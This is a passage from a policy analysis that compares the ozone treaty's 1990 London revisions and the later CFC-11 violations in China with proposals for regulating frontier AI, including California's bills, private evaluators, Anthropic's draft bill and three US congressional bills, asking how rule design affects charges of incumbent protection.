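Governments revised the treaty in London in June 1990. Two parts of the package that brought in the developing countries were already in the 1987 text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), though people often credit the whole package to the London meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) shows what was new.

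| | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in CFCs | Half by 1998–99 | All by 2000 |
| Delay for developing countries that used little | Ten years | Ten years |
| Money | A promise to "facilitate" aid | A Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" |
| Technology | A promise to "facilitate" access | "Every practicable step" to transfer it on fair and most favourable terms |
| Buying CFCs from non-members | Banned from 1990 | Banned from 1990 |
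| Selling CFCs to non-members | Banned from 1993 for developing members only | Banned from 1993 for every member |
| Votes on deeper cuts | Two-thirds of members, if they used at least half of the CFCs | Two-thirds, with a majority of both developing and other countries |

"Incremental costs" are the extra costs of switching to a safer gas. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment for that gas costs $1.4 million, the incremental cost is $400,000.

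The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered $9 million, or $15 million if the other major consumers joined. Seven developing countries and seven others would run the fund together, and neither group could outvote the other. The London text also says developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology. A country that can't comply because these haven't arrived can notify the other members, who may not start proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

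India's delegate said that some provisions of the original treaty had "discriminated against developing countries" and that the new text met many of their concerns, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend the new text at home. China joined on June 14, 1991, and India on June 19, 1992 (Ozone Secretariat, *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements*, 2009).

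### Which change did the work?

India and China turned down the treaty in 1987 even though it already included the ten-year delay and trade limits, so those terms can't have been enough by themselves. The London meeting added money, a firmer promise of technology, an equal vote and a tighter trade ban.

Pfluger concludes that both countries joined mainly for the money and technology, and that these incentives worked because they were backed by the threat of trade limits. This fits China well, since it had asked for a fund and joined within a year of getting one. In the month China joined, members raised the fund's budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. By then, 13 developing countries had joined since the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

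Other countries' decisions to join are harder to explain by money from the fund. Mexico joined in March 1988, long before the fund existed, and Brazil in March 1990, while governments were still negotiating over it. South Korea joined in February 1992 and took no money from the fund for giving up CFCs, but it exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, which members were preparing to stop buying from non-members. Twelve countries, including Pakistan, joined in the last three months of 1992, just before the ban on selling CFCs to non-members began. The approaching ban may have prompted them, but so may the fund, which governments had agreed that November to make permanent.

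The promise of technology was probably worth less than it seemed, because governments had rejected compulsory licensing, leaving DuPont and its competitors in control of their patents. The effect of the equal vote is unknown, but the rich countries gave up little by agreeing to it, and it addressed the complaint that they had written the rules for everyone.

A country could escape the trade limits by joining the treaty, and members could trade with a non-member that met the same limits as members did. India, by contrast, could not have met the nuclear suppliers' condition without letting inspectors into its weapons plants. This difference may have mattered to outsiders.

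The fund's budget grew to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for the next three years, according to the Multilateral Fund. It now also helps developing countries reduce their use of HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Since the treaty links developing countries' compliance to this funding, the shortfall may give some of them a formal reason to fall behind.

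### A banned gas over eastern China

Developing countries had to stop making CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010. The treaty relies on each government to report its own production, and according to those reports, the ban had worked. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists found more CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, in the air than the reports could explain. Emissions had been rising since about 2012.

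The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated Chinese foam makers that year and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, as it describes in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then located much of the source using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China in some weather. They used weather data in computer models to work out where the polluted air had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than before 2013, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and their surroundings. That was at least 40 to 60 percent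 of the global increase. Nobody knows where all of the rest came from, partly because there are few such stations elsewhere.

Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, and the emissions fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates them at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes a year before the rise. No treaty member had to impose trade limits on China. The publicity and the Chinese inspections came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam in buildings and will leak out over decades.

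The episode is weak evidence about resentment of the treaty, since the Chinese government had reason to stop the factories and the foam makers were probably saving money. It does suggest a weakness in the incentives. Pfluger notes that Chinese foam makers sold mostly at home, so trade limits gave them little reason to change, and that they had switched because of the fund's money. A grant that pays for new equipment once can't stop a workshop from going back to a cheaper gas later.

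Atmospheric monitoring has found other discrepancies. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports an unexpected increase in another foam gas. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to unreported CFCs from chemical plants. Some of these CFCs may be legal, because the treaty doesn't count CFCs that factories use up making other chemicals.

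### What made ozone an easier problem

Fewer than six large companies dominated the CFC business, so governments could negotiate with nearly all the major producers. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but anyone can copy an open-weight model, whereas the supply of CFCs depended on factories continuing to make them.

The substitutes did the same job as CFCs, so drivers and shoppers hardly noticed the change, and DuPont could sell the substitutes. A company that gives up a dangerous AI capability, or a country that gives up nuclear weapons, may have no equivalent to offer its customers or its army. For a related reason, Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone treaty could be copied for climate change, where the costs would fall heavily on particular industries.

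Scientists could also measure the harm and the cheating. The hole over Antarctica persuaded people who didn't read the scientific papers, and a station in South Korea could detect a Chinese violation without China's permission. The full ban helped too, because governments didn't have to decide how much each country could keep producing permanently. By contrast, the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and most rules for AI would let the leading companies keep their models.

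## Which design features make a safety rule look less exclusive

Developing countries that had called the ozone treaty unfair joined it within a few years, while the nuclear treaty still draws the same complaint after half a century. Part of the reason is that refrigerators work just as well with a different gas, but nuclear weapons have no harmless substitute. Governments can do little about that, but they can choose whom a rule covers, who helps write it and what excluded people get in return.

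The table compares these choices in the eight cases. "Outsiders" are the people, firms or states that a rule shut out or put at a disadvantage. Biosafety has two rows because crops and viruses turned out so differently.

| Case | Who asked for the rule | Who bore the cost | Did outsiders have a say? | What they received | Did anyone independent check the danger? | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
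| California's AI bills | A state senator and safety groups | Developers of the largest models | Yes, through amendments and a working group | A plan for public computing, with no money | Experts reviewed the evidence in 2025 | Fought the first bill hard, the second much less |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals | The companies | Leading developers, perhaps startups that use open models | Only in public argument | Promised exemptions | Not yet | Attacked the companies (there is no federal law to obey) |
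| Two European laws | The European Commission | Software makers, providers of large models | Little at first, more later | Exemptions and a lighter legal category | The danger was not the main dispute | Foundations prepared to comply, Meta refused a voluntary code |
| US block on Fable | The US government | Anthropic and all its users | No | Access again after 18 days | No, only Anthropic and the government | Asked for access, talked of building their own |
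| Nuclear supply | Supplier states | Buyers outside the treaty, or wanting enrichment plants | In the treaty, not in the suppliers' group | Technical aid, inspection of their neighbours | Few disputed it | Most complied, India and Pakistan built bombs |
| Modified crops | Governments and campaigners, with some industry support | Universities and small firms | Little | A lighter procedure in Argentina | Many studies, mostly finding no added danger | Changed crops, bought licences or gave up |
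| Flu viruses | The WHO's network | Poor countries that supplied samples | After Indonesia's protest | A promised share of vaccines | Few disputed it | Indonesia withheld samples, then resumed |
| Low-power radio | Established broadcasters | Would-be small stations | Yes, but Congress overruled the FCC | Nothing until 2011 | Yes, and found little harm | Mostly waited, some broadcast illegally |
| Ozone | Scientists and governments, later DuPont | Makers and users of CFCs | Yes, with an equal vote from 1990 | Money, extra time, a promise of technology | Yes, and found serious harm | All joined, some Chinese factories cheated |

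Outsiders cooperated most fully over ozone, where they had a vote, funding, extra time and convincing evidence of the danger. Because they had all four at once, and giving up the dangerous product was unusually cheap, we can't tell from the table how much each one contributed. A more useful comparison is how people reacted when governments changed a rule while the danger stayed the same.

### Small firms and small dangers

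A rule can exempt people because they are small or because they are harmless, and in radio small users are often harmless. The FCC lets anyone use a one-watt Wi-Fi router without a licence because such a weak signal can't disturb anyone far away, so this exemption hardly reduces safety.

Company size is a worse guide to danger in AI. Ball (2025) estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that an expensive capability costs about a tenth as much within twelve months. On that estimate, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $10 million in a year and $1 million in two. SB 53 places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but most companies that could spend $1 million on training earn far less.

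Ball makes the opposite complaint about the same trend, that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that can't afford to comply. Both problems can occur at once, because cheaper chips let more companies reach a threshold of 10^26 operations while better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Ball adds that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

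Ball proposes regulating the leading companies and everything they build, instead of individual models. SB 53 partly takes this approach by using a revenue threshold. The threshold reassures startups, but a startup that builds something dangerous has only light duties, or none.

Lawmakers could instead end an exemption when a model shows dangerous abilities in a test, however small its developer. An early draft of SB 1047 had a rougher version of this rule in its performance clause. Wiener replaced the clause with a cost threshold that reassured small companies, and Newsom then objected that the bill did not cover small models. A threshold based on danger protects people better, but one based on size is easier to defend against the charge that it protects incumbents.

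### Duties that fall first on the strongest

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to cut CFCs. The delay was fair because rich countries had used most of the CFCs, but it left room for a large rise in consumption. It also wasn't enough to persuade India or China to join.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections straight away, but it sets no deadline for the five nuclear powers to fulfil their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. That gave Brazil an argument for refusing stricter inspections, though it may also have had other motives.

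The leading AI developers may also be the most dangerous, so it is natural to regulate them first. But an exempt developer could catch up without anyone watching. A rule that starts with the leaders therefore needs a date or an event that brings the others in, as the ozone treaty had.

### A say in the drafting

Consulting outsiders seems to work when they share the rule's aim. Europe's open-source foundations first protested against the Cyber Resilience Act and later wrote guides to it. Fei-Fei Li, a leading critic of SB 1047, helped with the preparatory work for SB 53. But Wiener's August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 changed few minds among people who opposed any regulation of models.

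People who get a say in a rule tend to have an organization and a lawyer behind them. The Python Software Foundation could lobby Brussels, but two-thirds of the people the Linux Foundation surveyed in January 2026 had little or no familiarity with the act.

Participants can weaken a rule, as Anthropic did with its amendment to SB 1047's enforcement powers, and each additional participant can slow the process. If a pandemic starts while the WHO's members are still negotiating their annex on sharing pathogens, countries will have no agreed system for diseases other than influenza.

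### Access and money

China asked for a fund to pay for replacing CFCs and joined the ozone treaty within a year of getting one. Paying for this carried almost no danger, because equipment for making foam with a safer gas is of little use to anyone planning harm. Nuclear aid is riskier because skill in handling uranium is also useful for making a bomb.

Unlike a centrifuge supplier, an AI company can give foreigners access to its technology while keeping control of it. It can run the model on its own computers, where it can look for misuse and cut off abusers, or it can publish the weights and lose that control permanently. The first option is much safer, but because the company can withdraw access, it is a poor reward for accepting safety duties, as British users of Fable 5 learned in June 2026.

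A government could make a safety rule look less exclusive by promising to withdraw access only for listed reasons and after a hearing. The ozone treaty similarly protects developing countries when promised money hasn't arrived. In AI, such a promise would slow the response to a real emergency, so it would probably need an emergency exception. Foreign governments would want to know who decides when that exception applies.

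### Testing the stated danger

An independent test is the only feature here that can show whether a charge of incumbent protection is right, while the others mostly affect whether people believe it. Established broadcasters said that small stations would ruin reception, but MITRE's engineers found that interference was confined to a small area near the transmitter. Industry called the danger to ozone uncertain, but scientists found that it was real.

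Who benefits while a safety question is unsettled matters as much as the answer. In December 2000, Congress restricted low-power radio and ordered a test in the same law, so broadcasters kept their protection while the test was carried out. MITRE reported the results after two and a half years, but Congress took ten years to lift the restriction. DuPont, by contrast, gained from a delay in regulation, because it could sell CFCs while scientists argued. A legislature that orders a test should also specify what happens if nobody acts on the result.

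When a danger grows quickly, waiting for proof may be worse than excluding a few people unnecessarily. The government's order on Fable was defensible for that reason for a few days, but it became harder to defend as time passed and officials published no analysis.

Testers also need to see things that companies would rather hide. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the audits in the June draft of a federal bill because they could expose "entrepreneurs' trade secrets", the Washington Examiner reported. The draft covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so few startups would have faced the audits. Leaks are still a reasonable worry, because an attacker could learn from a stolen test result exactly what a model can do.

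### A way in and a date for review

People accept a restrictive rule more easily if they know how to meet its requirements. Countries outside the ozone treaty, for example, could avoid its trade restrictions by joining or by meeting the same limits as members. A plant breeder in Argentina can find out early whether a gene-edited crop needs the full review.

By contrast, an applicant to the Nuclear Suppliers Group can accept every published guideline and still be vetoed, and the organisations on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 could lose their place at any time.

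A published entry test lets dishonest applicants see what they must do to pass. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. A state can also join, benefit from membership and then leave, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If existing members have discretion, they can refuse an applicant they have good reason to distrust, which a list of conditions may not allow.

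A scheduled review lets lawmakers act early and correct the rule later, and it gives outsiders a date on which to press their case. Acting early helps because, as the technology scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, a new technology is easy to control before lawmakers know what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time they know. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to AI.

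A scheduled review gives outsiders power only if something happens when the reviewers fail to agree. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995, stays in force even when a review conference ends in deadlock. A rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it gives outsiders more leverage, but it may lapse while the danger is still growing, and a company can plan to wait until it expires.

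A review can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. Ozone negotiators replaced a planned 50% cut in CFCs with a full ban three years later, and persuaded more countries to join in the process.

### What surveys of the public add

Two experiments have tested how a rule's design affects public opinion. Both used a conjoint survey, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

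In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. The survey's proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. But the countries disagreed about who should make the rules.

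| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
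| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

The two countries with the strongest AI industries were the only ones whose citizens didn't favour international rules. This fits the idea that people want a say in rules that others would otherwise write for them, though Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask about exclusion. To explain Brazil's more surprising result, they suggest that people are more open to companies governing a complicated technology where the state is poorly equipped to do it. If so, a treaty that requires a large government regulator in every country might be less welcome in some of the countries it is meant to include.

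In one study, trust in technology companies had no significant link to support for regulating AI. Similarly, many Americans in the Verasight poll supported outside review even though they thought the industry's proposals served the industry.

The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about climate agreements for *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). Support was higher for agreements that cost less, shared the cost according to familiar principles of fairness, included more countries, and imposed a small penalty on a country that missed its target. People in all four countries reacted to these features in much the same way.

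Two findings from the climate experiment conflict when a government wants to reassure outsiders. Excusing poorer countries may look fair, but it leaves fewer countries to carry the burden, and people preferred wide participation. The ozone treaty achieved both by including everyone and giving some members longer to comply. All four countries in the climate experiment were rich, so it shows what the likely insiders would accept but not what would persuade other countries to join.

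Neither experiment measured compliance. People give up nothing by picking one imaginary proposal over another, so their choices are weak evidence of whether a ministry will admit inspectors or a developer will report an accident. Governments in democracies have some reason to follow public opinion, but Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 without regard to it. The surveys are better evidence of whether a government could get a rule adopted at home.

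### Private regulators

Some proposals aim to prevent capture by changing who does the regulating. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) suggests that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The government would supervise the regulators and could presumably withdraw a licence from any that did a poor job. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. In 2025, Sacks responded to one of his posts with the charge of regulatory capture.

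Private regulators could hire people and develop tests faster than a government department, while the companies they regulate wouldn't set the goals. Competition among them might also make compliance cheaper for small developers. But Clark and Hadfield themselves warned of capture and collusion. For example, credit-rating agencies, paid by the sellers of mortgage investments, gave high ratings to many investments that collapsed in 2008. The US aviation regulator also left much of the safety checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two of the planes crashed. The two also found more encouraging examples in the certification of medical devices and the regulation of British lawyers.

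Ball's version is voluntary. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. A startup that can't afford certification could still operate without it, which sounds less exclusive than a licence. But companies that can afford certification would gain a valuable legal advantage. Developers of open-weight models might also find it hard to get this protection, since Ball notes that they often can't monitor how people use their models or stop them from removing the safeguards.

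A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, shows how the details can go wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That clause would stop a company from withholding the fee after a bad report, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time, which is the same problem rating agencies had.

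The draft also let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would have overridden some state laws as well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft arguably made it harder to block a dangerous release than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests had won out. If Hashim is right, the draft was closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to the barrier against startups that Sacks had warned about. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had been advocating openly since June.

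Economists have tested a way to make evaluators less dependent on their clients. Factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just inside the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and re-checked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A government could pay AI evaluators in the same way, though evaluating AI is far harder than measuring smoke.

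The simplest alternative is for the government to do the testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It adds that the agency's staff and tools limit how effective a requirement to test before release can be. Government testers can be captured too. Karpf's worry that evaluators would end up wanting jobs at Anthropic applies equally to civil servants, who would probably earn much less than the people they were checking.

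### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, American lawmakers had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and Congress had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is good for safety, but companies that sell across the country would still have to follow several sets of rules, and this was the fairest part of Sacks's complaint in 2025.

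| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
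| Distinctive feature | Leaves developers the most freedom | A licence for each advanced model | Liability, and limits on the pace of development |

The FRONTIER Act looks the least exclusive. Its July version, which Trahan sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte, varied developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One sponsor said it focused on only a "handful of companies". So it had a size threshold and put its duties first on the strongest companies, and developers wouldn't have to ask permission before each release.

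The bill lacks a federal safety standard that developers must meet. Independent organisations would check companies without one, so much depends on how they choose their tests and who pays them. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, welcomed the bill because he wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. The July version would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum and added a category of risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, so protecting state laws may have lost it some Republican support.

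Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman asked for this kind of licence in 2023, which set off the dispute about regulatory capture. The Act would probably draw the same accusation, with some justification. A three-month wait for approval would inconvenience Google but could ruin a startup with a year's cash. If the regulator refused to approve powerful open-weight models, startups that build on them would lose out too.

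The Trump administration already vets advanced models informally, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as putting that practice into law. A statutory licence could be more open than private letters and meetings in Washington, provided that the law sets out the conditions for approval, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. It would then offer a known way to gain admission, which foreign users and smaller companies lacked in June.

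In September, a day after Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors were one of the most promising suggestions and that he was glad the biggest companies wanted regulation. He added that the law should apply to all companies, since voluntary promises weren't enough. Critics could also quote these remarks, and people who judge a rule by its supporters may think the bill favors Anthropic, although Schiff's agreement with Amodei doesn't mean that it does.

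The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators would test them before a company used them internally or released them, so the evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for fees. The bill also comes closest to what campaign groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for in September. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they wrote that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards. They sent it two months before the sponsors published their outline, so it isn't an endorsement of the bill, but it shows that groups outside the industry also wanted binding government standards.

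In an announcement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders", so outsiders have at least been invited to comment. Startups and open-source developers might notice that he didn't mention them. The sponsors also promised due process.

The draft would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or inputs such as computing power, can grow. Whether this protects incumbents depends on the limit's design. If every developer could at most double its computing power each year, and all did so, one that started with a quarter of the leader's computing power would still have a quarter after five years, and the ranking would not change. If the limit applied only to developers at the frontier, others could catch up. That would be fairer to them, but more companies would reach dangerous capabilities.

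The draft would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties. Liability is fairest for harm the developer could have prevented, but a large company can pay a judgment that would bankrupt a small one. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. The delay gives smaller firms time to prepare, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

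The comparison of the three bills lists no benefit for outsiders in return, such as the public computing cluster in California's laws, and no date for reviewing the rules. None of the bills gives other countries a part in the decisions. Blocking a dangerous American model would protect people in Pakistan as well as in the United States, but Pakistan's foreign minister had asked that pacing should not become gatekeeping, and all three bills would leave the decision to the US Commerce Department.

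Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The private firms that win these first contracts may already have clients and experience when Congress votes on a law. They would then be incumbents too, with an interest in what the law requires of auditors.
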